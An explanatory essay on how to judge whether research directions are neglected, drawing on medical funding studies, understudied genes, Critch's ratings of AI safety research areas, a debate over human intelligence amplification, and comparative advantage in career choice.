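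The measured strength of the overall relationship also depends on the method. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding*, compared 26 conditions, leaving out HIV/AIDS because it distorted the rest of the comparison. In 2019, none of their five measures of burden accounted for more than about 5% of the variation in funding. The 2021 study had found 29% for the same agency and year. One reason for the difference is that the 2021 study used logarithms, which compare diseases by ratios and so give less weight to the few that receive very large sums. NIH funding follows burden loosely, but a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the method used.

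Carter and Gevorkian attribute the relationship's recent decline to Alzheimer's disease, for which the US government sharply raised research spending in 2016. They add that some researchers responded by mentioning Alzheimer's in grants that had little to do with it. Part of the recorded increase may therefore be existing work relabeled as Alzheimer's research.

### Whose burden

Medical research worldwide follows burden even less closely. *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans, Shim and Ioannidis, 2014) matched 111 conditions with the articles published on each. An extra 10 million DALYs worldwide was associated with 5.1% fewer articles the next year, but the confidence interval ran from 10.7% fewer to 1.0% more. The abstract reports a significant negative relationship for every type of article. By the usual 5% standard, the main results support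 this only for clinical trials, so it is safer to conclude that global research as a whole had no clear relation to global burden.

Within each country, disease burden and research were strongly related. For every extra 10 million DALYs a country lost to a disease, its researchers published about 74% more articles on that disease. Researchers respond to the illnesses around them, and rich countries, which have different illnesses from poor ones, publish most of the research. Evans and colleagues also estimated the size of the market for treating each disease by multiplying the DALYs lost in each country by its income per person. An extra $10 billion in market size was associated with 3.6% more articles.

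Whether tuberculosis looks neglected depends on whose burden we count. It does so little harm in the US that it gets more research money per American DALY than anything else in the table. But *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* (Wang 2026) discusses work by the philosopher Philip Kitcher and a co-author, who compared global research spending with global deaths and concluded that tuberculosis and malaria get far too little.

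In the largest study of this kind, *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help sort 8.6 million articles from 1999 to 2021 into 16 groups of diseases. They measured the mismatch between research and disease burden with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two have the same distribution and rises as their distributions differ more. Cancer and neurological disorders had a larger share of research than of disease burden, while cardiovascular diseases and disorders of mothers and newborns had a smaller share.

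Between 1999 and 2019 the mismatch fell by about half. The team recalculated it with each disease's share of research held at its 1999 level, and the mismatch fell just as much. When they held the burden constant instead, it didn't fall at all. Infectious diseases had become less harmful, which brought the world's burden closer to what researchers were already studying. So the measured neglect of a disease can shrink without any increase in research on it. The team also checked whether research responded to changes in burden after a delay of up to ten years, and found no such response.

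Covid was the exception. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 8% of the global disease burden in 2019 to 16% in 2021, and their share of research rose from 3% to between 12% and 14%.

### Why burden isn't good effort

Under Kitcher's *fair-share principle*, each disease should get research in proportion to the suffering it causes (its burden), leaving tractability aside. In the logarithmic model, the effort that would be good is proportional to weight (importance times tractability), so the principle would be exactly right if burden measured importance and every disease were equally tractable.

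Accounting for tractability can reverse a conclusion about which problem is neglected. Suppose one disease causes 60% of the burden and another 40%, but the second is three times as tractable. Multiplying burden by tractability gives weights of 60 and 120, so out of 100 researchers, 33 should work on the first disease and 67 on the second. If 50 work on each, the first has ten too few judged by burden alone, but 17 too many once tractability is included.

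Differences in tractability may not fully explain the actual gaps. HIV/AIDS gets about 330 times as much NIH money per American DALY as COPD, which is more than the 100-fold range of tractability that supposedly covers most problems. The comparison also leaves out other differences between the diseases. HIV does most of its harm in other countries, it could spread, and research on it has helped with other diseases, including drugs for hepatitis C. Gillum and colleagues found that AIDS still received more than expected when they used worldwide or projected burden. They also point out that there are already proven ways to prevent smoking, so new discoveries may be less necessary for COPD. These considerations would narrow the gap, but none of the studies estimates by how much.

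Defenders of the NIH's choices often appeal to scientific opportunity, which is close to tractability. Ballreich and colleagues doubt that it explains the pattern, because the relative chances of a breakthrough among dozens of diseases would have had to stay nearly the same for over a decade. That seems unlikely to me. They suggest a likelier cause, which is that researchers who have built careers on a disease want its funding to continue.

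Burden is also a questionable measure of importance. Wang notes that back and neck pain caused 3.37% of global DALYs in 2019, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. If they were equally tractable, the fair-share principle would give them almost the same amount of research. Someone who thinks we should help the worst off first will object, because a typical malaria patient loses far more than a typical person with a bad back. Burden statistics also attribute each lost year to a disease rather than to underlying causes such as poverty. Research on the health effects of urban green spaces might slightly reduce several diseases, but it gets no fair share under this principle because it isn't tied to a particular disease.

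The NIH is only one funder of medical research. *Financing of U.S. Biomedical Research and New Drug Approvals across Therapeutic Areas* (2009) covered eight areas of medicine from 1995 to 2005. Companies were the main funders in all but HIV/AIDS, other infectious diseases and cancer, where the NIH paid for most of the research. The NIH may therefore seem to spend too much on AIDS partly because companies funded less of that research. In 2006 industry spent 1.6 times as much on medical research as the NIH did, but Gillum and colleagues could not find a breakdown of industry's spending by disease.

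A gap between effort and burden is therefore a reason to look more closely. *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* takes this approach to health aid rather than research. HIV/AIDS and other sexually transmitted infections receive 34% of health aid and cause 6% of the burden. The study doesn't call this misallocation, because donors may have good reasons for the difference, such as stopping contagion.

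### Genes that hardly anyone studies

Research on human genes offers a better test because we can roughly compare effort with tractability as well as importance. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) used a statistical model to predict the number of papers published on each of 12,948 genes. The model used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of the genes, such as their length and how much protein they produce. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect, and 15 of the features alone gave 0.61.

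Scientists had suspected that each of the 15 features made genes easier or harder to study by traditional methods, so the early choices may have been sensible. A gene that produces plenty of protein in many tissues is easier to work on, and if two genes matter equally, it is reasonable to start with the easier one.

But attention stayed on the same genes even as methods improved. The number of papers on a gene up to 2010 correlated at 0.84 with the number from 2011 to 2015. The 16% of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. For 27% of genes, nobody had ever published a paper devoted to them, although data that could help plan experiments already existed for 83% of these.

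To measure importance, Stoeger and colleagues asked whether people tolerate mutations that disable a gene, and whether genetic surveys of large populations had linked it to a disease or other trait. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show these signs of importance, but they received 13 times as much attention. If the signs measured a gene's full value and all genes were equally tractable, the most studied genes should receive only three to five times as much attention under the logarithmic model. But the signs are crude, because each is either present or absent, and two genes that both have one may differ enormously in how much there is to learn about them.

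One of the clearest cases is the gene C1orf106, which has the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. It had also appeared repeatedly in experiments on gene activity, yet nobody followed it up until shortly before the 2018 study. Researchers then found that it helps regulate the junctions between cells.

*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* examined when researchers drop little-studied genes. Experiments that test thousands of genes at once often identify such genes, but scientists shift towards familiar ones when they summarise and write up the results, and the shift persists in later studies. This kind of neglect is easy to miss when counting researchers, because many people run the experiments.

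The same thing happened during the pandemic. Scientists moved to Covid in large numbers, but *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that they mostly passed over human genes that large-scale experiments had linked to the virus, unless those genes were already well studied. The result was early, and its authors could not yet tell how important the genes were or whether other teams had begun work on them.

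### Past, present and future effort

Each of these studies requires a choice about which years of effort to count. Annual funding is a *flow*, while the total effort since a direction began is a *stock*. In research, diminishing returns depend mainly on the stock.

Suppose an old research direction and a new one have the same weight, and 50 researchers work on each. The old one has received 1,500 researcher-years over 30 years, and the new one has received 100 over two years. They are equally crowded by present headcount, but if returns are logarithmic in accumulated researcher-years, the next year of work is worth 15 times as much in the new direction.

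Future effort can reverse this. Suppose 500 people a year will work in the new direction over the next ten years, while the old one stays at 50. By then the new direction will have had 5,100 researcher-years and the old one 2,000. If we care only about how much people know at the end of the decade, an extra year of work is worth about two and a half times as much in the old direction as in the new one. If results are useful as soon as they arrive, the newcomer's early work in the new direction also has value until others would have done the same work.

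Research effort can also shrink. Of the articles on HIV/AIDS and sexually transmitted infections led by researchers in sub-Saharan Africa, 41% acknowledged US public funding. Schmallenbach and colleagues simulated an end to US funding for research led from abroad and found that within five years the global mismatch would be 0.25 instead of 0.20. Someone who counts today's researchers may therefore underestimate how neglected these infections will soon be.

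The stock isn't always a good guide either, since a new method may reach results that the old ones couldn't. When fracking arrived in the oil industry, for example, earlier drillers had already emptied many of the easiest wells, so it would have been wrong to treat the whole industry as new. But they had used up little of the oil that only fracking could reach. The right comparison is between that oil and the effort already put into reaching it.

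Measuring the benefits of past effort is harder still. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* compared 38 groups of diseases and found that those with more NIH funding in 2007 had a higher burden in 2017. The paper took this to imply that the research had helped. But funding and burden both change slowly, so we would expect the same pattern even if the research had achieved nothing. The paper also compared total funding from 2006 to 2017 with the change in burden, but nobody knows how long research takes to improve health.

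### Drawing the boundary

Fields outside medicine rarely have an official list of problems, so the person making the estimate has to decide what each problem includes. A common mistake is to use a broad definition for importance and a narrow one for effort. For example, someone might estimate the importance of improving institutional decision-making by imagining governments and companies that make much wiser choices, then count only the people who describe their work as "improving institutional decision-making". If 100 people use that description and 10,000 others do relevant work under other names, the estimated marginal value will be about 100 times too high. We can correct this by either counting everyone doing relevant work or reducing the importance to what the 100 could achieve by their own methods.

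Estimates leave out some effort because it is hard for the estimator to see. People know their own network and its favourite approach, and may never hear of the volunteers, companies or foreign agencies working on the same problem. They may also miss a past attempt that failed. Protecting rainforests can look neglected to someone who knows of only two or three charities that do it, although natural solutions are reportedly among the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy.

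Nobody can count all the research effort on a problem, so people often compare a slice of it, such as one country's spending in one year. This works if the slice is a similar fraction of the total for each problem. Suppose the NIH spends $400 million on one disease, which is 80% of all research spending on it, and $100 million on another, which is 20%. Total spending is $500 million on each, but NIH spending alone makes the second look four times as neglected. A slice from a single year can mislead in the same way when one field is growing fast. For Alzheimer's disease, spending in 2019 exaggerates how much work people had done in the previous decade.

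An advocate can also make a cause look better by widening it. Suppose a project to vaccinate 100 people scores about the same as a rival project. The advocate then adds 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone whom hardly anyone can reach. Vaccinating everyone would do about 1,000 times as much good, so importance rises 1,000-fold. Almost nobody was trying to vaccinate the extra people, so neglectedness barely changes. Tractability must fall, but the claim that it varies only 100-fold between most problems seems to limit the fall to a factor of 100. The score therefore rises tenfold, even though the next dollar will vaccinate the same people as before.

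The mistake is in the tractability term. If 1% more money vaccinates one more of the original 100 people, it solves 1% of the narrow problem but only about 0.001% of the wide one. This 1,000-fold drop in tractability cancels the rise in importance, so the score doesn't change. The 100-fold rule was a claim about typical problems, and the wide problem isn't typical, because it consists almost entirely of people the project can't help.

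Researchers can overstate a problem's importance without being dishonest. Someone who studies how to share out resources in space might count the value of whole galaxies, although anything she does now could affect only a small part of their future. It is safer to define the problem as the part that present methods could solve with unlimited money, and to estimate the importance of that part alone.

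The wide definition is the right one when one piece of work would make progress on the whole problem. If the project were to develop a vaccine that needs no refrigeration, for example, it might help people in the war zone as well as the original 100.

### Neglected solutions to crowded problems

A field can also be defined too broadly to reveal a good opportunity. For example, total spending on the problem of nuclear war hides how little goes to foods for a nuclear winter. Similarly, if a world spent as much on disease as ours does but put nearly all of it into measures less effective than mass vaccination, the total would hide how little went to vaccination.

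Breast cancer may be a real example. The NIH gave it more funding than its burden predicted in both 1996 and 2006, so by the usual comparison it isn't neglected. But Stoeger and colleagues describe CCDC170, a gene linked to breast cancer, as poorly studied. Its protein is unusually acidic and highly charged, which may be one reason researchers have avoided it. A newcomer with a method that works on such proteins might find more to do in breast cancer than in a disease with much less funding.

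She would still need to check what the neglected solution competes with. Aptamers are short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to particular molecules, and a company that builds sensors from them has hardly any direct rivals. But its customers want to detect a molecule and don't care how, so it competes with every other kind of laboratory test for that molecule. If the existing tests work well, the small number of aptamer companies doesn't show that the world needs another one.

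How narrowly to define a direction also depends on how far ahead someone is planning. A scientist choosing her next experiment can look for a particular gene that others have overlooked. A student who won't finish training for eight years can't rely on that gene still being overlooked, so she has more reason to choose a broad problem and learn skills useful for several solutions to it.

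## Experts' judgements of which research areas are neglected

AI safety research has nothing comparable to medicine's DALYs or the surveys geneticists use to look up which genes are linked to disease. Nobody has measured how much harm would follow if work on a given topic stopped, so a student who wants to know which topics are neglected has to rely on someone's judgement. Critch's ten ratings, mentioned earlier, are judgements of this kind. He published them in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), and other researchers argued with him in the comments.

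### Ten areas, scored out of ten

Helpfulness is how much contributions to an area serve what Critch calls *existential safety*, the prevention of human extinction or comparable harm from AI. Educational value is what a researcher who cares about existential safety would learn by working in the area, whether or not her results help anyone. Neglect is judged by comparing technical progress with the progress needed.

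| Area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Performance when conditions differ from training | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | What agents are and how they decide | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training AI systems that interact with each other | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
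| Preference learning | Capturing what people want in a form a machine can use | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended effects while doing a task | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Making an AI system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Making a system's decisions fair | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
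| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Holding people responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch called the scores "entirely subjective". He had formed his views over two years of writing a longer work on AI and existential safety, and he barely adjusted them for what other researchers thought. He warned that this made his opinions more variable than is usual in academic writing.

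Critch's helpfulness scores rest on the theory that governments seldom require something companies can plausibly call impossible. If the methods needed to meet a demand are ten years of research away, a company can keep calling it impossible. That is harder if the methods are a year away, and harder still if they already exist. So he thinks the most useful thing a computer scientist can do is guess what the public will demand of AI in the next 10 to 30 years and start showing that it is feasible.

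Preference learning shows why he kept the scores separate. His neglect score for it fell from 5 to 1 in five years, because advertisers have always wanted to model what people like and more researchers had taken up reinforcement learning, where the methods were new. He also thought that further progress would do little for existential safety. But he gave it 4 for educational value, since a machine that respects our wish to keep existing may need a usable description of that wish. So a student could have good reason to study preference learning without trying to advance it.

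Agent foundations is the most neglected area in all three columns. Critch thought that about half the world's progress in it came from the small staff of one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He still gave it only 3 for helpfulness, because people can misuse the results. Its score for educational value is the highest in the table, because its researchers question assumptions that other approaches to safety rely on. For example, suppose AI systems carry out an operation a million times, and a single failure would be catastrophic. To be just 55% sure that nothing goes wrong, we need to be about 99.99994% sure of each operation.

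Interpretability and accountability both scored 8 for helpfulness and were equally neglected at first, but Critch expected their neglect to diverge. Companies would want interpretability because developers work faster when they can see what a system is doing. Accountability has no such commercial appeal. Critch compared AI companies with drug companies, which must be certified before developing a synthetic virus, follow standard safety procedures and let outsiders audit them. In 2020 he knew of no comparable public rules for dangerous AI that a company kept inside its own laboratory. He gave accountability only 3 for educational value because there was so little technical work to learn from, but he hoped this wouldn't put people off.

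Multiplying helpfulness by neglect gives one possible ranking. For 2020, accountability comes first with 56, interpretability second with 48 and computational social choice third with 35. With the 2030 forecasts, interpretability drops to 16, level with side-effect minimisation and behind agent foundations and human-robot interaction. That drop would matter to someone who started a doctorate in 2020 and expected to do most of her work after finishing it.

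But Critch didn't multiply the scores, and multiplying them may count neglectedness twice. He judged the helpfulness of interpretability "on the margin today", so its score of 8 may already be high partly because so little work had been done on it. He also didn't say that an 8 means eight times as much as a 1.

The table also leaves out directions that nobody is working on but somebody should be, because Critch scored only areas where groups of people were already working and publishing. The average neglect score falls from 6.5 in 2015 to 4.6 in 2020 and a forecast 2.8 in 2030, with declines in all ten areas. The scores couldn't all improve at once if they measured shares of a fixed pool of researchers, but they can because progress accumulates.

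### What his readers disputed

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter on AI alignment, covered only the helpfulness scores, because he saw the most disagreement there. That disagreement affects the neglect scores too. If an area would do more good than Critch believed, the world probably needs more progress in it, so the same progress to date would leave it more neglected than he thought.

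Robustness is an example. Paul Christiano suggested that a company might release an AI system once its combined reliability and speed were good enough. Progress on robustness would then make the released systems somewhat slower but more reliable, and therefore safer. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that companies in effect wait for a fixed level of it. On that view, progress leads companies to release sooner but doesn't make the product safer. Both made claims about how companies behave that could be investigated, but neither offered data.

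Shah accepted the theory about regulation but drew a different conclusion. Most public demands will be vague, such as a demand that AI systems be fair. To meet that demand, engineers have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does when conditions change. The training step is very close to preference learning and the last step is robustness, so two areas that scored 1 for helpfulness might be among the best ways to do what Critch wanted.

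Koen Holtman, who had worked for a company that makes medical equipment, doubted that regulators need new techniques. Such companies must document each step of development, and a regulator can keep a product off the market if the records aren't good enough. Governments could require the same records from AI companies without any advance in interpretability, fairness or accountability research, so he ranked those three areas lower. He ranked other areas higher because they have no low-technology substitute. One of these was corrigibility (designing AI systems that let people correct them), which isn't in the table.

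The broadest objection concerned alignment, in the narrow sense of getting an AI system to do what a particular person or institution wants. About half of Critch's motive for writing was his belief that alignment isn't enough, because the worst dangers come from many systems and many people interacting. Christiano answered that if each system does what its user wants, people can use those systems through existing firms, governments and markets. He thought those institutions needed improving, but didn't think computer scientists were the best people to improve them. Another reader, Sammy Martin, asked why anyone should put all their hopes on plan A, alignment, "when plan B is relatively neglected". Christiano replied that he was trying to understand why plan B should be much more important even before considering neglect.

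As his reply suggests, the neglect score doesn't measure how much the research would achieve. If technical research on interactions among many AI systems would achieve little, the few people doing it may be the right number. Vanessa Kosoy listed what we would need to know to decide: how fast each kind of work will advance without extra help, how hard it is, whether one kind has to wait for results from the other, and how bad it would be if a small group controlled well-aligned AI. She found the case for shifting effort away from ordinary alignment less convincing than Critch did, and asked for more detailed arguments on those points. Critch responded with a second post describing the disasters he had in mind.

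### Testing the forecasts

The forecasts run to 2030, so it is too early to judge them. If neglect changed steadily from 2020, interpretability would score about 3.6 in 2026 and agent foundations about 7.4. Nobody can observe these scores directly, but the reasons behind them imply things that someone could count.

The forecast for interpretability was based on commercial demand. If that reasoning was right, the number of people and papers should have grown quickly since 2020, with much of the growth inside companies. Flat counts would be strong evidence against the forecast. Rapid growth would support the reasoning but wouldn't confirm the score, because the progress needed could grow too. Suppose we read the scores as percentages, so that researchers had made 40% of the progress needed in 2020 and will have made 80% of that same amount by 2030. If AI systems become so much more complicated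 by then that the progress needed doubles, the neglect score will still be 6.

A count of papers also doesn't show what the research is for. Critch expected he might lose enthusiasm for interpretability if the work came to serve only commercial or military purposes. A large literature on finding bugs faster would then hide a shortage of the work he cared about, much as the size of the fairness literature did in 2020.

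For agent foundations, he predicted that academic research wouldn't grow much by default, though he said posts like his might change this. Apart from MIRI, most of the work he recommended came from two university groups, Vincent Conitzer's at Duke and Joe Halpern's at Cornell. With so few groups, the researchers should be fairly easy to count, but the count would be volatile because one organisation's change of plan could halve the world's output. A fall in numbers would fit a high neglect score, but it could equally mean that researchers had tried the problems and found them unproductive, in which case fewer people ought to work on them.

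Even the total number of AI safety researchers depends on who is counting. In one EA Forum thread, a commenter who had talked to various researchers estimated that fewer than 50 people were doing promising work on existential AI safety and fewer than 200 were thinking about the subject full time. The lower figure depends partly on a judgement about which work is promising.

A fairer test would be to have several researchers who haven't seen the 2030 column agree on what "needed" means, then score the same areas now. This would also show how precise such scores can be. If informed people typically differ by three points, they could detect, at least roughly, the forecast four-point fall for interpretability, but not the one-point fall for agent foundations.

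### Should more people work on making humans smarter?

A dispute from August 2026 is almost entirely about how much effort would be good. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, TsviBT (2026) argued that human intelligence amplification, the use of technology to make people more intelligent, gets far less money and talent than it should. TsviBT expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can think and learn as generally as people do, to take over the world soon after someone builds it, unless people have solved alignment. He thinks alignment is so hard that it needs better thinkers more than it needs money, and he regrets working on it himself instead of starting on amplification a decade ago. Someone who agreed with him could accept that agent foundations has made far less progress than it needs to, and still not want more of today's researchers to work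 on it.

His preferred method is *reprogenetics*, biotechnology that would let parents make choices about their future children's genes. To support his claim that the field is tiny, he asked readers whether they would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up amplification. The numbers are rhetorical, but his critics mostly accept that few people do this work. TsviBT (2026), in *New cause area*, had found only a handful of results when he searched the EA Forum for the subject by name. Some money is available from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant-maker. TsviBT (2026), in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, invited scientists with relevant projects that needed funding to get in touch.

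People usually reply that AGI will arrive too soon. Children born today would take 15 to 25 years to become useful researchers, and the technology to give them much higher intelligence doesn't exist yet. TsviBT agrees that reprogenetics will be almost totally useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but he says we can't be confident it will. Suppose amplification would rescue humanity in 50 years, and extra work now brings that forward to 40. The extra work then saves the world if AGI would have arrived in between. He calculated how likely that is for a 5% and a 10% chance of AGI each year, given that it hasn't come already. The last row extends the calculation to 20%.

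| Chance of AGI each year | Chance within 15 years | Chance it comes between years 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 5% |
| 10% | 79% | 1% |
| 20% | 96% | 0.01% |

A one-point reduction in the risk of extinction would be enormously valuable, so someone who thinks AGI is 79% likely within 15 years still has a reason to want this work done. At 96%, the work is about 80 times less valuable, which leaves hardly any reason to want it done.

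The result also depends on what people expect if AGI doesn't come soon, which they seldom say. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within 15 years. If it hasn't arrived by then, she would conclude that the problem is much harder than it looked and give it only a 2% chance each year after that. She therefore gives it about a 2% chance of arriving between years 40 and 50, twice the figure in the middle row, although her estimate for the first 15 years is nearly the same as in that row.

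These figures are for the whole effort, not for one more researcher. They assume that the extra work gains ten years and that smarter people would rescue humanity once they existed. If the chance of a rescue is one in five, the 5% becomes 1%. If gaining the ten years takes 10,000 person-years of work, each person-year reduces the risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. To decide how many people should do this work, we would have to compare that reduction with what they could achieve elsewhere, for instance by campaigning for a pause in AI development. TsviBT puts a pause first, but argues that it would be wasted unless somebody used the time to find a lasting solution. If amplification is the only lasting solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making the pause a year longer.

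TsviBT thinks AGI may be further off because today's AI systems owe most of their abilities to imitating what people have written, and still learn new things much less efficiently than people do. A commenter thought recent progress had weakened this argument, citing systems that had found new theorems and new ways to break into software. TsviBT answered that he had never expressed much doubt that current research would achieve such things, so these results did not change his view much.

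He also explains the neglect in a way that doesn't depend on AGI being far off. Suppose everyone correctly believes that one field matters more than another. If each person chooses the more important field without checking how many others have done the same, the second field gets nobody, though it should have had a few. TsviBT says that funding and talent for reducing the risk from AI are divided in this way, since nobody keeps a list of who is working on what. The argument works if returns diminish and the first few people in the second field would do enough good to justify working there, but it doesn't establish whether "a few" means five people or 500.

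The LessWrong moderator who featured the post expects AGI sooner than TsviBT does, at least without a successful pause, but still agreed with him. The moderator wrote that people might disagree about when to stop adding researchers, but that the field needs more now. If three people work on amplification, someone who thinks ten would be right should call it 70% neglected and someone who thinks 300 would be right should call it 99% neglected, but both can encourage a fourth person to join.

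Other critics accept that AGI may be a long way off but think the effort would fail for different reasons. One commenter said that short timelines have roughly no effect on how much of this research gets done, because law and social stigma prevent it anyway. TsviBT replied that tens of people had given him short timelines as a main reason for not getting involved. Another commenter warned that most countries prohibit genetic modification for intelligence and that a young researcher might waste a career on something so unpopular. TsviBT pointed out that the surveys cited as evidence of this unpopularity dealt mainly with gene editing, which isn't the method he favours, and didn't cover intelligence. He conceded that people in a 2020 Pew Research Center poll generally considered changing a baby's genes for intelligence a misuse of technology. But he thinks the stigma is also why easy opportunities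 remain, since hardly anyone has tried to make the case to the public. The stigma would then be a reason for neglect unrelated to the research's value, unless the public is right to object.

Adults can consent to being amplified, as a commenter noted, and researchers would see the results sooner. But TsviBT doubts that adult methods would be faster overall without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If someone set one up, he says, he would probably drop his present work and join. Geneticists can compare the genes and abilities of people already alive, whereas an experiment on an adult brain might take a year and produce one data point. He therefore thinks the right amount of effort for adult amplification is either very large or fairly small, because a moderate effort might not get far enough to be useful.

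The most serious objection is that amplification could make things worse. One commenter argued that earlier attempts to interest very intelligent people in AGI had mostly sped up AI development. Another reasoned that if more people are building AGI than are working to make it safe, raising everyone's intelligence helps the builders more. TsviBT described his post as a collection of arguments in one direction and didn't address this objection there, though he has written about it separately. If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a campaign page seeking funders and scientists, suggests a possible benefit, which is that companies would have less excuse for rushing to build superhuman AI if human brainpower were already producing rapid progress in science and medicine. TsviBT makes the same point but presumes that the effect isn't very large. If the harm outweighs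 this and amplification's other possible benefits, the right number of people to work on it is zero.

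## Combining neglect with comparative advantage

The marginal values in the models are for a typical researcher, but individual researchers differ in how much they would add to each direction. Someone who has spent ten years on protein structure will probably add more there than in a field that is short of people but whose methods she has never used. Before she moves, she needs to estimate how good she would be in each direction as well as how short of people each one is.

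### Who is best at the work and who should do it

A person has an *absolute advantage* over someone else at a task if she can do it with less time or other input. She has a *comparative advantage* if she gives up less by doing it, that is, if her opportunity cost is lower. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a post on the EA Forum, explains the difference with an example from a textbook by the economist Gregory Mankiw. The basketball player LeBron James can mow a lawn faster than Kaitlyn can, so he has the absolute advantage. But he would give up the $30,000 he could earn from a television commercial, and she would give up only $50, so she has the comparative advantage and should do the mowing. The post adds that LeBron should still film the commercial even if he is the best lawn-mower in the world and earns no more from commercials than other celebrities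 do.

Career advisers also talk about *personal fit*. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* defines this as how productive someone would be in a job in the long term, relative to the other people likely to take it. In the altered example, LeBron's personal fit is better with mowing than with commercials, but mowing is the wrong job for him.

An employer who only wants a task done well should look for absolute advantage. Two people dividing several jobs between them need to know their comparative advantages. Personal fit helps one person predict how far above or below the usual standard she would be at a job, but she can be an excellent fit for work that isn't worth doing or that plenty of others already do.

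### When to move

To combine fit with neglect, we multiply them:

contribution = marginal value of the direction × the person's productivity there

Productivity here is a multiple of what a typical researcher in the direction would do, so it is the same thing as personal fit. A researcher in direction A should therefore move to direction B only if

marginal value in B / marginal value in A > her productivity in A / her productivity in B

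In the earlier example with five directions, the marginal value was 0.82 in A, which had too many researchers, and 2.73 in B, which had too few. The ratio is about 3.3, so a researcher should move if she is less than 3.3 times as productive in A as in B. Take two researchers, P and Q:

| Researcher | Productivity in A | Productivity in B | Contribution in A | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
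| P | 8 | 2 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

P is better than Q at both kinds of work, but she is four times as productive in A as in B, so she should stay in A. Q is only twice as productive in A, so he should go to B. Together they would then do about 9.3 units of good. If they swapped places they would do 7.1, and if both worked in A or both worked in B they would do 8.2.

P's decision is close. She should move too if her productivity in A is 6 instead of 8. Q's decision is much less sensitive to error, since he should stay only if he were more than 3.3 times as productive in A. The calculation also leaves out the time people lose when they change fields, which researchers have tried to measure.

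The shortfall in a direction roughly indicates how much productivity someone can lose by moving there and still do more good. If returns are logarithmic, someone in a direction with the right number of people should move to one with a 90% shortfall if she would keep more than a tenth of her productivity. With square-root returns, she would need to keep about a third. For a 50% shortfall, the thresholds are half with logarithmic returns and about 70% with square-root returns.

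Unusual values work in the same way. If Christiano's argument is right, someone who cares about animals ten times as much as society does should, all else equal, work on their behalf unless she would be less than a tenth as productive there as elsewhere. His note for 80,000 Hours lists comparative advantage, special insight and access to particular opportunities among the competing considerations.

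According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage*, people would do best to work where they have a comparative advantage if the market for doing good were perfectly efficient. The actual market isn't efficient, so an area may be worth working on despite a weaker advantage, perhaps because others severely neglect it. Under the movement rule, the neglect is severe enough if the ratio of marginal values exceeds what the person loses in productivity.

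Good fit doesn't help if a research direction has no value, because being more productive at worthless work still produces nothing of value. A gifted designer of clinical trials will run better trials of homeopathic remedies than anyone else and still find no remedy that works. If the direction is harmful, good fit increases the harm. Where a typical researcher does 20 units of harm, someone three times as productive does 60.

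The skills that someone learns in a useless research direction may still be worth having later. A very rough formula from 80,000 Hours allows for this by adding a role's impact to its *career capital* (the skills, connections and reputation it provides), then multiplying the sum by fit. Critch's separate scores for educational value serve a similar purpose. But career capital is useful only if the person eventually moves to a direction that is worth something.

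### Competing for one place

The movement rule is enough when each person can join any direction without affecting who else does. When people compete for a few places, comparative advantage matters too. Suppose that the marginal value in B rises to 4.1, five times the value in A. P would then do 8.2 units of good in B instead of 6.6 in A, so by the rule she should move, and so should Q. But if B has only one vacancy, they do 9.8 units in total if P takes it and 10.7 if Q does. Q should therefore have the job, although P is twice as good at it and an employer who compared their applications would choose P.

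80,000 Hours describes a similar case with two people, Carlie and Dave, and two jobs. Carlie would do two units of good in research and seven in outreach, and Dave would do one and four. If outreach has unlimited room, both should work there. If each job needs only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave should do research, for a total of eight units, whereas the reverse would give six. Dave then has the job he is worse at, even though Carlie would do it better than he does. The article calls research his comparative advantage, which it defines as the job where he would have the most impact after allowing for coordination with others.

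The article's definition of comparative advantage differs slightly from the economists'. Carlie would give up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research and Dave would give up four, so by the textbook test Carlie has the comparative advantage in research. The article instead compares whole jobs: by taking the research job, Carlie would give up five units of good and Dave would give up three. This comparison is right when each vacancy takes exactly one person and we are adding up units of good.

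The textbook test becomes the right one if research and outreach are useful only together, so that we multiply them instead of adding them. An appendix to the article works through this case and again puts Dave in research, because 7 × 1 = 7 is more than 2 × 3 = 6. However, the appendix lowers Dave's outreach figure from four to three, and with the original figure the second product would be 8 and the advice would reverse. A small change in someone's abilities, or in how the two jobs combine, can change who should do which job.

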